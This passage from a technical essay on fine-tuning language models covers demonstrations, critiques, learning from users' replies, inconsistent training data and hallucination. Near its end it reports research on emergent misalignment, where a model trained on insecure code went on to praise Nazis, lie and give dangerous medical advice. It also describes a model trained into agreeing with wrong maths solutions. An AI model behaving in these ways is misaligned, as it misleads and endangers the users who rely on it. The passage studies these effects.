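When Ye and Benton trained the story proxy only on the expert's scores, over-optimisation began within 200 steps of every update, even with as many samples as in the last row of the table. A proxy trained only on the written comments recovered about 80%, the same as one trained on a similar amount of comments and scores together.

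Training on fewer samples still requires a lot of reading. The smallest fine-tuning run on stories began with 3,000 assessments and added 1,500 in each round. At 20 minutes per story, a person would need 1,000 hours for the first 3,000. A human expert would probably be less consistent than Claude, which acted as the expert here. Claude both supplied the comments and measured the results, so the experiment shows that the models learned to write stories that Claude rates highly, and readers might disagree with those ratings.

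Fine-tuning the proxy is also SFT, with the assessments as demonstrations of judging. But none of the baselines involved training the writer on stories the expert wrote. The results therefore support asking an expert for comments instead of scores. They don't show whether she should write comments or stories.

### Learning from the user's next message

Users often critique a model's work without being asked, as when Maya replies "More formal, please" to a draft email. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) train on such replies in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*. Their method uses the same kind of reward as Shenfeld and colleagues' self-distillation, with the user's reply in place of a demonstration. It penalises words in the draft that become less likely once the model has seen the reply. Maya's comment on the whole email therefore corrects particular words without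 her having to mark them. In one example from the paper, a user asked for a more formal work email, and the method strongly penalised "Quick", "Hey" and "Just". Replies unrelated to the draft, such as a sum to work out, produced rewards near zero.

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 real conversations, selected because users had corrected or complained about an answer. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a general test of answer quality, rose from 49.3% to 51.9%, compared with 50.7% when the conversations were chosen at random. These gains are small, but the data cost nothing to label.

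The same conversations make poor demonstrations. SFT on the assistant's side of them lowered the win rate of the smaller Qwen3-4B from 37.9% to 18.9%, while learning from the users' replies raised it to 46.1%. The assistant's answers came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and some were worse than Qwen's own. Users were dissatisfied in more than half of the conversations, but SFT trained Qwen to imitate the answers regardless of how users had reacted.

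In a personalisation test, Qwen3-8B simulated a user who wanted concise, casual and beginner-friendly summaries. After 50 replies from this user, Qwen3-4B's summaries beat the original model's more than 85% of the time, and after 200 replies, more than 95%. When the user's preferences flipped after 250 interactions, the model quickly reversed what it had learned. In another test, it learned three compatible preferences one after another and kept the earlier ones.

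The trained model matched, and sometimes beat, one that had the user's full profile in its prompt. Kleine Buening and colleagues see this as a success for learning from replies, but a sentence asking for concise, casual and beginner-friendly summaries would have given much of the benefit without 50 rounds of complaints. Learning from replies is more useful when the user can't write that sentence, and this experiment couldn't include such a user because the simulator worked from a written profile. Real users also leave many complaints unsaid. The Google developers, for example, mostly fixed code by hand instead of writing a new prompt.

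### What a critique adds to an instruction

An instruction describes what a user wants in general, but it doesn't identify what is wrong with a particular draft. *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants* (Shen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for concise troubleshooting advice. One draft buries the solution under background information, and another leaves out an essential step. The same instruction applies to both drafts, but the first needs material cut and the second needs a step added.

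Shen and colleagues trained four LoRA adapters, for warm, impersonal, concise and thorough answers. They too used self-distillation, with a teacher that read a description of the wanted style and another model's critique of the adapter's latest answer. They then compared the adapters with three alternatives on 499 requests, using a language model as judge.

| Alternative | Win rate of critique-based training |
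|---|---|
| The description in the prompt, with no training | 61.7% |
| The same training with the description but no critiques | 59.6% |
| SFT on answers written with the description and critique | 54.4% |

The second row isolates the value of the critiques because both methods used the same descriptions. The third row compares the method with something close to ILF, and the advantage is small. In a second experiment, in which simulated students reacted to a tutor, SFT on revised answers remained competitive.

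This approach can also treat brevity and tone as separate preferences. Answers from the warm and concise adapters combined beat those from the concise adapter alone 72% of the time and those from the warm adapter alone 89% of the time. Tone was easier to learn than length. The critic soon approved of most warm and impersonal answers, but concise ones improved more slowly, and thorough ones had the lowest approval at the end.

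Critiques can also do harm when an answer is already good. Shen and colleagues skipped the update whenever the critic found an answer satisfactory, and the resulting adapters won 61% of comparisons with adapters updated on every answer. A developer who asks for a critique of every draft should therefore let the critic reply "no change".

### What people can put into words

Critiques and instructions depend on users being able to say what they want, which is often difficult. In DITTO's user study, GPT-4 did slightly worse with participants' own prompts than with their examples. Spangher and colleagues tried to measure which ideas language can convey from one model to another. One model followed an instruction to label texts, for example by whether a joke ends with a surprise. A second model, given only the labelled texts, wrote its best guess at the instruction. The first model then labelled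 other texts using this guess, and the researchers checked whether the labels matched those from the original instruction.

They did this for 1,270 criteria and 14 models, and fitted curves to show how results improved with model capability. Performance had already reached the target level for 321 criteria and was still improving for another 884. For the remaining 65, it levelled off below the target, which even GPT-5.6 did not reach. Many of those 65 depend on knowing who wrote a text and for whom, such as a comedian's voice or a community's in-jokes. They aren't necessarily difficult for people. The researchers found earlier studies of human agreement for 37 of the 65, and people agreed moderately or strongly on 76% of those 37. Maya and her sister may both recognise the way Maya jokes with her, yet be unable to convey it to a model through any instruction.

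In this experiment, adding four labelled examples to a written definition raised the information conveyed by only 0.006 bits with the two largest models tested, and slightly lowered it with three smaller ones. This is weak evidence against demonstrations, because the examples were yes-or-no judgments and the model that sent the definition had also chosen the labels. The examples therefore mostly repeated that model's reading of the definition, whereas Maya's emails contain her own choices.

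Instructions have a clear advantage in cases that the examples don't include. Suppose one in fifty of Maya's emails proposes a meeting with someone abroad, and she always wants the time zone included. The chance that seven randomly chosen emails contain even one such case is

1 − 0.98⁷ = 13%

She can cover all of them by writing "Give the time zone when the other person is abroad". Prohibitions are even harder to demonstrate. If she never promises a client a delivery date in her emails, the model can't learn from them whether she forbids such promises or just hasn't had occasion to make one.

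Maya can also explain her example to the model. With the email to Tom, she could add "I want it short, but clients should still get a greeting", which takes a few seconds and resolves much of what the email leaves open. If she finds that hard to write, a model can infer a description from her emails for her to correct. If it suggests "brief and informal", for example, she only has to cross out "informal".

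## What goes wrong when demonstrations are inconsistent?

Suppose Maya's company wants one email model for her whole team and collects 50 sent emails from each of ten people. Some open with a greeting and others don't, a few write badly, and one has been pasting in text from a chatbot. SFT raises the probability of all 500 emails, so a model that learns them perfectly will write in each of these ways some of the time. Experiments on coding and general questions show that models usually learn more from uniform answers written by another model than from varied answers written by people. But the model being trained usually already assigned high probability to the uniform answers, which may matter more than their uniformity. And when people make different mistakes, the inconsistency can be nearly harmless, because the most common answer is still the right one.

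### Four ways for demonstrations to disagree

Suppose author k wrote a share wₖ of the demonstrations and produces output y with probability πₖ(y | x). With enough data and training, SFT leads to

π(y | x) = w₁ × π₁(y | x) + w₂ × π₂(y | x) + …

This model behaves as if it picked an author at random and then wrote like that person, rather than blending the authors into one intermediate style. Suppose Maya and Tom each wrote half the emails, and Maya opens 30% of hers with "Can" while Tom opens 1% of his that way. Once the model has written "Can", the probability that it is continuing one of Maya's emails is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.01), or about 97%, so the rest should sound like her. A real model trained on a few hundred emails may not separate the styles as well.

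The effect on users depends on why the authors differ. If six of the ten colleagues like greetings and four don't, nobody has made a mistake, but the model will include a greeting in 60% of its emails, whoever is using it. Everyone will then get some emails they would have written differently.

Differences in skill are worse, because some of the demonstrations are bad. A model that copies the demonstrations perfectly gets the weighted average of their authors' rewards. If authors averaging 0.9 wrote 80% of the emails and authors averaging 0.4 wrote the rest, the model averages 0.80, below the better group's 0.9. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, gave this as a reason not to train on expert demonstrations. They cited earlier work on summaries, which found that SFT can train a model to match low-quality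 examples at the expense of the real goal.

One person's demonstrations can also be inconsistent because she adapts to her reader. Maya greets clients but not Tom. If the prompts in the training data don't mention the recipient, her choices look random, and the model will sometimes greet Tom or leave out a client's greeting. Half-finished edits have a similar effect because they fix a fault in one email but leave it in another.

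Emails the colleague pasted from a chatbot cause a different problem. They are already probable under the model, so training on them with SFT changes little. But if they make up 10% of the data, a model that copied the data perfectly would still write chatbot prose 10% of the time. DITTO would also rank one chatbot's email above another's and treat the difference as the colleague's taste.

Text from another model can also carry over that model's identity. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports this problem in the synthetic data for OLMo 2, an open model. Examples that mentioned a date cutoff were associated with models that invented their own cutoffs and began answers with "As an AI language model...". The developers removed those examples from the data for two later versions. They knew which data was synthetic, but a company that pays people to write demonstrations may not know which ones came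 from a chatbot.

### The same questions, answered by people and by models

*SCAR* (Li, Hua and colleagues, 2024) measured how much uniformity matters by training models on different answers to the same questions. The human answers came with 10,000 coding questions from Stack Exchange, a site where volunteers answer each other's questions, and 1,000 general questions from LIMA, an expert-curated collection. A chat model then wrote two more answers to each question, one by rewording the human answer while keeping its meaning and the other without seeing the human answer. Rewording makes the language more uniform but should leave the ideas unchanged, so comparing the three sets helps separate the effect of wording from the effect of ideas.

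They measured two aspects of style. Linguistic form covers wording and layout, such as function words, sentence length, punctuation and bullet points. Surprise is how improbable an answer is given the question, as measured with Llama 3 8B. For both, a large spread across answers means the set is inconsistent. To keep the comparison fair, they dropped questions where the rewritten answer was much more or less surprising than the original, which left 944 coding questions and 407 general ones.

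They then trained CodeLlama 7B on each set of coding answers and tested its programs in four languages. For each set, the table shows how much the answers differ in their variety of function words, how GPT-4 rated a sample of them for correctness, and how often the trained model's first program worked. The last column gives the results when the training was repeated with all 10,000 questions.

| Who wrote the answers | Spread of word variety | Correctness rating | Working programs, 944 questions | Working programs, 10,000 questions |
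|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 24.2 | 3.70 | 26.6% | 31.7% |
| GPT-3.5, rewriting people's answers | 8.2 | 3.70 | 29.8% | 31.7% |
| GPT-3.5 alone | 8.1 | 3.45 | 31.0% | 35.1% |
| Llama 2 70B, rewriting | 11.9 | 3.54 | 29.8% | 30.2% |
| Llama 2 70B alone | 13.5 | 2.71 | 30.9% | 33.1% |
| Llama 2 13B, rewriting | 7.5 | 2.68 | 26.6% | 26.9% |
| Llama 2 13B alone | 8.9 | 1.70 | 26.4% | 25.1% |

With 944 questions, GPT-3.5's answers led to 4.4 points more working programs than human answers did, although GPT-4 rated GPT-3.5's answers slightly less correct. Rewriting the human answers gave about three-quarters of that gain. The rewritten answers were as correct and as surprising as the originals, so their more uniform wording is a plausible cause of the improvement.

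But with 10,000 questions, rewriting no longer raised the share of programs that worked first time, which stayed at 31.7%. GPT-3.5 had again made the wording much more uniform, reducing the spread from 22.3 to 8.0. The chance that at least one of ten attempts worked rose, though, from 46.6% to 48.8%. Uniform wording may help mainly when examples are scarce, because a small model can't otherwise learn which features of an answer matter. The larger set also included the questions the researchers had filtered out, so size may not be the only reason for the change.

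The answers from Llama 2 13B show that uniformity can't make up for bad content. They were nearly as uniform as GPT-3.5's, but many were wrong. As demonstrations, they were about as useful as people's answers with 944 questions, but 6.5 points worse with 10,000. Results improved at least a little with more examples for every other set of answers, but got worse for this one.

The spread figures exaggerate the difference between people and models because human answers also had much higher word variety on average, and spread tends to rise with the average. As a share of the average, the spread was 39% for people and 24% for GPT-3.5 alone, which makes the human spread about 1.6 times as large instead of 3 times.

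### Uniform, or just familiar?

Other language models also usually assign higher probability to a chat model's answers than to human answers. The usual measure is perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the SFT loss. The first three tokens of Maya's email had an average loss of 2.30, so their perplexity was 10, the same as if the model had been choosing among ten equally likely tokens each time.

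For the general questions in the SCAR experiment, uniformity and familiarity changed together. The table shows the average and spread of perplexity for each set of answers. The last column shows how often Llama 3 8B, after training on that set, beat a version of GPT-4, with a larger Llama model as the judge.

| Who wrote the answers | Average perplexity | Spread of perplexity | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
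| People | 4.42 | 1.53 | 1.9% |
| GPT-3.5, rewriting | 4.02 | 1.52 | 3.6% |
| GPT-3.5 alone | 2.51 | 0.64 | 5.7% |
| Llama 2 70B, rewriting | 3.51 | 1.45 | 4.0% |
| Llama 2 70B alone | 2.09 | 0.42 | 6.3% |
| Llama 2 13B, rewriting | 3.10 | 1.19 | 3.8% |
| Llama 2 13B alone | 2.06 | 0.38 | 6.2% |

Li, Hua and colleagues attribute the higher win rates to the smaller spread, but the lower average would explain them equally well. A third possibility is that the judge, itself a chat model, favoured the models that had learned to write like one. That would also explain why Llama 2 13B's answers did so well here, even though GPT-4 rated them less helpful than answers written by people. The coding tests don't have this problem, since a program either passes or fails.

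Ren, Wu and Liu (2024), in *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, tested familiarity more directly. They had GPT-4 or Claude 3.5 answer 1,000 training questions and paraphrase the answers, then separated the versions to which the model to be trained assigned high probability from those to which it assigned low probability. The two sets had the same meaning. Training on the probable versions worked better in all 12 comparisons, which covered two models and three tasks, though some of the gaps were tiny. With GPT-4's answers to algebra problems, Mistral 7B reached 30.3% accuracy after training on the probable versions and 23.1% after training on the improbable ones.

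Extra detail can't be the main reason machine-written answers work better. Mistral reached 30.2% accuracy after training on GPT-4's own answers to the algebra questions, which averaged 329 tokens. It reached only 22.3% when GPT-4 had instead expanded the human solutions into detailed steps, which averaged 484 tokens. In another test, Mistral rewrote people's solutions to school maths problems in its own style, without help from a stronger model. Training on the 74% of rewrites that still had the right answer raised its accuracy to 51.0%, compared with 43.4% for the full set of originals.

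Training a model on answers it already gives a high probability can even work better than using answers from a single author. Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025), in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, collected answers to the same reasoning questions from several models. For each question, their method, GRAPE, kept the answers to which the model being trained gave the highest probability. They compared this with taking every answer from Llama 3.1 405B, the strongest model in the pool, which should have produced a more uniform set. Mistral 7B averaged 36.3% on coding and maths tests after training on GRAPE's choices and 32.7% after training on the 405B model's answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 41.5% and 38.8%. That model averaged 31.7% after training on three times as many randomly chosen answers.

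Wider surveys have found similar results. In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models and found that data with lower perplexity for the original model tended to improve it more. Perplexity often predicted improvement better than the data's similarity to the test did. But the datasets they compared also differed in many other ways.

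The best evidence that uniform demonstrations help comes from the SCAR coding test with 944 questions. Rewriting the human answers with GPT-3.5 made their wording much more uniform but barely changed their average perplexity (1.84, compared with 1.85 for the originals). The model trained on the rewritten answers still produced working programs about 3 points more often than the one trained on the originals. Greater familiarity with the rewritten text is unlikely to explain that gain, although the perplexity figures come from Llama 3 8B, not the model being trained.

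The SCAR researchers also got worse results when they chose training examples by lowest perplexity than by a combination of style and quality. However, the perplexity rule compared answers to different questions, so it could have just picked easy questions. Zhang, Dai and Peng avoided this problem by comparing answers to the same question.

Familiarity therefore has broader support than uniformity. It mattered across several models and tasks, while the gain in first-time success from uniform wording disappeared with 10,000 questions. But the tests of familiarity may partly measure uniformity, because picking the most probable answers probably also makes a set more uniform. A cleaner test would compare two equally uniform sets of answers to which the model assigns different probabilities.

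Unfamiliar demonstrations can also damage other abilities, as DITTO's did. In tests by Ren and colleagues, Mistral solved 41% of school maths problems before training. It solved 26% after learning to answer common-sense questions from human explanations, but 46% after learning the same questions from GPT-4's explanations. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) similarly reports that a model that handles both images and text kept more of its earlier knowledge after training on its own answers than after training on GPT-4o's.

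Training on human data doesn't always give worse results than training on model-written answers. *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Mistral scored 77% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation of a text, after training on the dataset's own labels. It scored between 56% and 66% after training on answers from three chat models.

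For Maya, how familiar an example is to the model is a poor guide to whether to use it. A maths solution can be reworded and stay correct, so a developer loses nothing by rewriting it in the model's style. Rewriting Maya's emails that way would make them easier for the model to learn from, but it would also put the greeting back.

Correcting the model's drafts is a possible compromise. Ren and colleagues had GPT-4 fix the mistakes in Mistral's own answers while changing as little as possible, then trained Mistral on the corrected answers. Its average accuracy over five tasks was 46.8%, the same as when it was trained on answers GPT-4 had written from scratch. Similarly, a draft Maya has corrected is probably easier for a model to learn from than an email she wrote herself, although the draft contains less of her style.

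### Where the human-written answers went

LIMA is the best-known attempt to get uniform demonstrations from people. According to Li, Hua and colleagues, its creators proposed that a model gets the knowledge it needs from its first training on a large body of text, so fine-tuning mainly has to teach it a style of answering. If so, a small set of careful examples should be enough. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on LIMA's data alone, without any reinforcement learning, brought large improvements.

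Later tests are less favourable to LIMA's human curation. Harada and colleagues trained ten models on 1,000-example samples from each of several datasets. LIMA brought no substantial gain over Alpaca or UltraChat, which both consist of text generated by OpenAI's models. However, most of their 12 tests measured knowledge, maths or coding, and could easily have missed the benefits of a dataset meant to teach a style of answering.

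The experts who wrote LIMA's human answers tried to keep a consistent style, but their answers varied much more than those of a chat model that wasn't asked to. In the SCAR measurements, the spread in average sentence length was 49 words for LIMA's human answers and 17 for GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions.

Recent open models use very little human-written demonstration data. One example is Olmo 3, whose developers published its training data. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that SFT for the smaller Think model, which reasons at length before answering, used about 2.27 million examples. Many of the prompts came from people, including 83,054 from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, and 6,800 from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. But models wrote the answers. DeepSeek R1 answered the chat prompts, and QwQ-32B wrote most of the new solutions for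 maths, coding and precise instructions.

The Instruct version used about 2.1 million SFT examples. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reuses this data, lists 7,132 from OpenAssistant, or about 0.3%. Human-written conversations are a very small part of the data, though a few other sources may also contain some human writing.

Inconsistency is probably only one reason for this shift. Models write answers far more cheaply than people do, and hardly anyone would write out the thousands of words of reasoning that a Think model needs to learn from. The shift also does not settle what to do about Maya's emails. Developers use machine-written answers for skills that many users want, but no other model can supply an example of how she writes.

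Demonstrations written by models can also be inconsistent. The example answers used to train Olmo 3 came from several models, and its developers removed those that mentioned other companies' models, contained incomplete reasoning or excessive repetition, or failed automatic checks.

### One writer with several styles

When one writer provides all the demonstrations, inconsistency mostly comes from the range of things she writes. To check whether this affects DITTO, Shaikh and colleagues had a language model rate the similarity of each writer's demonstrations from 1 to 5, then compared the ratings with DITTO's gain over few-shot prompting. The correlation was 0.42, so the gain tended to be larger for writers whose demonstrations were more alike.

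A correlation of 0.42 accounts for about 18% of the variation between authors. The estimate is also uncertain because the benchmark had only 20 authors. Even with all of them included, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0 to 0.73. Subject matter could also partly explain the correlation, as it could the journalists' high scores.

They suggest sorting a person's documents into groups with similar styles and training a separate set of LoRA weights on each group. That could work for someone with hundreds of documents. But if three of Maya's seven emails are to colleagues, two to clients and two to her sister, each set of weights would learn from only two or three emails, and DITTO did noticeably better with seven than with two. Each set would also have to learn for itself whatever she does in all her emails, such as putting the request first.

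Stating the recipient in the prompt is simpler and keeps the emails together. Without it, the model learns

π(y | x) = Σ_c P(c | x) × π(y | x, c)

where c is the recipient. With it, the model can learn π(y | x, c) directly, and Maya's greetings to clients no longer contradict her emails to Tom. This costs almost nothing, because someone has to reconstruct the prompts for her sent emails anyway and the recipient's address is on every one of them.

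### When mistakes cancel out

Inconsistent demonstrations can still teach a model the right answer if people make different mistakes. Suppose each person independently handles a type of request correctly 60% of the time. A model that reproduces their mix of answers will also be right 60% of the time, but one that always gives their most common answer can be right far more often, depending on how many people gave demonstrations and how much their mistakes overlap.

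| Demonstrators | Everyone who is wrong makes the same mistake | No two people make the same mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 5 | 68% | 91% |
| 25 | 85% | Over 99.9% |
| 101 | 98% | Over 99.9% |

With enough demonstrators, the most common answer is essentially always right. When mistakes vary widely, the correct answer doesn't need a majority. If 30% of people give it and ten different mistakes have 7% each, it is still by far the most common.

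SFT only provides the probabilities, so the developer has to make the model favour the commonest answer. The usual way is to lower the temperature T, a setting that raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 60% and four different mistakes have 10% each. At T = 0.5, the right answer rises to

0.6² / (0.6² + 4 × 0.1²) = 90%

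If all the mistakes were the same, it would rise to only 0.6² / (0.6² + 0.4²) = 69%.

Few datasets contain 25 answers to the same request, so a model usually has to learn from answers to similar requests. Mistakes then cancel out only if the right behaviour recurs across those answers. For example, if each colleague sometimes forgets to name the meeting, the model can still learn to name it from the emails that do. But if one colleague gives a client the wrong delivery date, the other emails won't contain the right one.

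The calculation also assumes that people make mistakes independently, so that others may outvote each person's mistakes. Colleagues who all learned from the same bad template will share its faults. If 60% of them bury the request in the last line, a model that favours the most common answer will do it every time. Pasted machine text carries the same risk, because five people who paste from the same chatbot are effectively one demonstrator and will tend to repeat the same mistakes.

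Differences in taste don't cancel out the way mistakes can, because no one's preference is wrong. If 60% of the colleagues supplying examples like greetings, sampling at a low temperature gives everyone a greeting. Ordinary sampling would sometimes leave the greeting out, which would suit the other 40%. Gârbacea sees the same problem of majority tastes being applied to everyone in pooled feedback.

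Models usually benefit from variety in the requests, which is different from inconsistency in the answers. The Olmo developers started with 100,000 examples, mostly of maths, science and coding, and added up to 100,000 from one other source at a time. According to *Olmo 3*, adding instructions written for a range of invented personas raised the average score from 39.2 to 45.9 and the score on a test of following precise instructions from 35.7 to 70.4. But one coding score fell from 35.4 to 25.0, so even useful variety can make a model worse at some tasks.

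### What developers can do

Written guidelines are the most obvious remedy. They work best for choices that have to be the same for everyone, such as whether an email names the meeting. A guideline can also settle a difference of taste by choosing one side, which makes sense for a company's official replies, but in a personal assistant it would replace Maya's taste with the company's. Guidelines also don't make poor writers good, and LIMA suggests that they leave a good deal of variation even among experts.

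Filtering removes examples after people have written them. SCAR is also the name of a filter that Li, Hua and colleagues built from their findings. It is a small network that gives each question and answer a score, R(x, y). They trained it to score a chat model's own answer above its rewriting of a human answer, and the rewriting above the human original. The main part of the loss for each pair is

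max( 0, m − R(x, better answer) + R(x, worse answer) )

so the loss is zero once the better answer leads by a margin m. They used only pairs in which both answers were good enough, because style alone could favour neat but wrong ones. When they dropped this rule and trained the filter on Llama 2 13B's answers, it began to pick consistent examples that contained errors.

Filtering worked well on some existing datasets. The official version of OLMo 7B had learned from about 320,000 examples and won 3.9% of comparisons with GPT-4. Training on the 5,000 examples with the highest SCAR scores raised this to 5.6%. On a set of 13,000 coding examples, the best 2,500 raised the average coding score of a 15.5-billion-parameter model from 37.9 to 40.1. Some of the improvement on general questions may come from using less data, since most of the other selection methods also beat the full set when the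 answers were synthetic. With coding data, fewer examples usually gave worse results. The filter added only about one to three points when a single model had written all the answers.

This filter would harm a collection of personal demonstrations because it learned to prefer text that looks like a chat model's. In the team's collection, it would probably favour the emails that the colleague pasted from a chatbot and discard Maya's. A developer could instead train a filter to recognise errors, or ask each person to remove emails they wouldn't want imitated. Either method would address poor skill without filtering by taste.

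Labelling each email by author separates the styles without discarding anyone's emails. SFT then minimises −log π(y | x, author), so the model can learn what the authors share from all 500 emails and what is particular to Maya from the emails with her label. ALT's quality labels work the same way, so one email could have both an author label and a quality label. However, a new colleague has no label, and the model can't learn much about an author from only a few emails.

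Bakker and colleagues avoided this weakness by representing people by their opinions instead of their names. They asked groups of people in the UK to write short opinions on political questions, such as whether to lower speed limits, and then had a model write statements that the whole group might accept. A reward model used each person's written opinion to predict how strongly they would agree with a statement. It could therefore make predictions for people who weren't in its training data, and it treated disagreement between people as information about them.

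The system generated 16 statements and chose the one with the best predicted agreement across the group. The choice depends on how the system combines people's predicted ratings. Suppose three people would rate one statement 7, 7 and 1, and another 4, 5 and 4. The first has the higher average, but its lowest rating is 1, compared with 4 for the second. The researchers tried several ways of combining the ratings and found no reliable difference in how people rated the chosen statements. When the system used the average, participants preferred its statements to those of prompted models more than 70% of the time, and to the best human-written opinion more than 65% of the time. For the team's emails, a few of a colleague's past messages could serve the same purpose as the written opinions.

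A later stage of training on comparisons can also repair some of what SFT gets wrong. In *Olmo 3*, further SFT on new answers from Qwen3 32B lowered a trained 7-billion-parameter model's average score from 70.3 to 64.5. When the developers instead used DPO to train the model to prefer the same answers to much worse ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter model, the score rose to 72.9. They suspect that the new answers were weaker than the data the model had already seen, so copying them no longer helped. The model could still learn from the difference in quality between the two sets through DPO.

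This makes comparisons a good way to remove the bad emails that SFT has taught a model to write. People will mostly agree that an email with no date is worse than one with a date, so training makes the first kind rare. But a comparison stage can also turn a mild difference in taste into a strict rule. Suppose the team prefers an email with a greeting 60% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the greeting is worth an extra reward of

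log(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41

If the model greets people in 60% of its emails after SFT and β is 0.05, the ideal solution multiplies the odds of a greeting by exp(0.41 / 0.05), or roughly 3,300. Only about one email in 5,000 would then have no greeting. With β = 0.5, the share without a greeting would be about 23%. Training usually stops before it reaches the ideal solution, but it moves in that direction, so colleagues who dislike greetings could be worse off than after SFT. Preventing this requires also giving the reward model information about whose preference it is predicting.

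## What do demonstrations teach that nobody intended?

Even careful, consistent demonstrations don't determine what a model will do with requests they don't cover. Experiments have confirmed that demonstrations containing facts the model doesn't know can make it answer other factual questions wrongly, and that demonstrations of one narrow fault, such as insecure code, can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Stopping training early often prevents both effects, but the harmful answers can stay hidden until a request resembles the training data.

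### Correct examples, wrong rule

The SFT loss depends only on the probabilities a model gives to the demonstrations. Two models that give the same probabilities to Maya's seven emails have the same loss, even if one would write an abusive letter to her landlord. Which of the two she gets therefore depends on the original model and the training procedure.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. They filtered the training reviews so that those mentioning ambiance all had a score of 3 or 4 and the rest had 2 or lower. Every score was correct, but the model could do fairly well just by checking for ambiance, and it then did badly on new reviews with the opposite pattern. In another experiment, Gemma 2B learned from conversations in which a user proposed a solution to a maths problem and the model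 praised it. The user was always right in these examples, so the model learned to agree with wrong solutions too.

The same thing could happen with Maya's emails. If she grants a request in all seven, they fit both a rule of granting reasonable requests and a rule of granting every request.

### Facts the model doesn't know

People who write demonstrations know things the model doesn't. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested what happens when a model is fine-tuned on facts it doesn't know. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. They used short questions, such as where a place is or who founded a company, and asked Google's PaLM 2-S each one 170 times before fine-tuning. They classed a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer, which was the case for 36% of the questions.

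They then trained the model on sets of equal size and tested it on other questions. The table compares a model at its best point, usually after 5 to 10 passes through the data, with one trained for 50 passes. "Well-known" facts are those the model reliably got right before fine-tuning.

| Facts in the training set | All test questions, best point | All test questions, 50 passes | Well-known facts, best point | Well-known facts, 50 passes |
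|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Sometimes answered correctly | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

After 50 training passes over unknown facts, the model got almost half of the well-known facts wrong. Well-known facts were the safest training examples, but training on facts the model only sometimes got right gave better results.

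Gekhman and colleagues also varied the share of unknown facts in the training set. Across these runs, a simple formula predicted accuracy well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned to answer, and U is the same share for unknown facts. Learning an unknown fact therefore hurt performance about as much as learning a known fact helped. But the model learned unknown facts slowly, so it had learned few of them when its performance peaked, and removing them from the data made almost no difference at that point.

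Another remedy was to replace the training answers to questions the model couldn't answer with "I don't know". When the model didn't know half the training facts, it answered 59% of the test questions and got 62% of those right. That works out at 36% of all questions right and 22% wrong, compared with 43% right and 57% wrong after ordinary training.

### Forgetting or guessing?

Gekhman and colleagues think the model learns a habit of giving answers that its knowledge doesn't support. Training on unknown facts also lowered accuracy on types of question absent from the training data, which fits that explanation. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced the effect in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 but argue for a different main cause. They taught a model invented facts about places with realistic names, such as "Bergadena",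 and about random codes. The realistic names made the model forget real places, and the damage grew with the number of new facts. The codes caused almost no forgetting, even with a million new facts.

If the model were only learning to guess, the codes should have done similar damage. The result suggests that new facts interfere with stored facts about similar things. However, Kaplan and colleagues counted only errors on questions the model had previously answered correctly, so they would have missed any guessing it learned to do about things it never knew.

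Penalising the model for moving away from a frozen copy of itself reduced the drop in accuracy on known facts from about 15 percentage points to 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. RLHF uses a similar penalty to keep a model close to its reference model. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that adding a small number of known facts late in training also helps.

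Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, tested longer answers, using 3,468 demonstrations volunteers had written for OpenAssistant. They split each answer into separate claims and quizzed the untrained Qwen3-4B on them. Another model then rewrote the answers without the claims Qwen couldn't recall, about a fifth of the factual ones. When too little was left, the rewritten answer could be a refusal.

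The trained models then wrote biographies of 500 people. The share of claims that the evidence supported rose from 36% with the original demonstrations to 56% with the rewritten ones. But refusals rose from 4 to 252, and supported claims fell by about half, from 5,061 to 2,561. Unsupported claims, calculated from these figures, fell from about 9,000 to 2,000. Some of this caution may come from the refusals in the rewritten data. Replacing the volunteers' factual answers with the untrained model's own answers brought no improvement, since those answers, though familiar to the model, could also contain invented facts.

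Maya's emails contain facts that no model would have access to, such as when the Q3 numbers will arrive. Removing these facts would spoil the emails, but she can put them in the prompt too, so that the example shows how to use a fact the model has been given, as with the meeting time in her edited draft.

### From insecure code to harmful advice

A narrow fault in the demonstrations can also have broad effects on a model's behaviour. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code and no warning to the user. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and call harmful or malicious answers "misaligned".

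The size of the effect depends on which questions are asked. Schreiber and Goldstein's *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that the original rate was 20% on eight questions selected for their interesting results, but 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes the effect as strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

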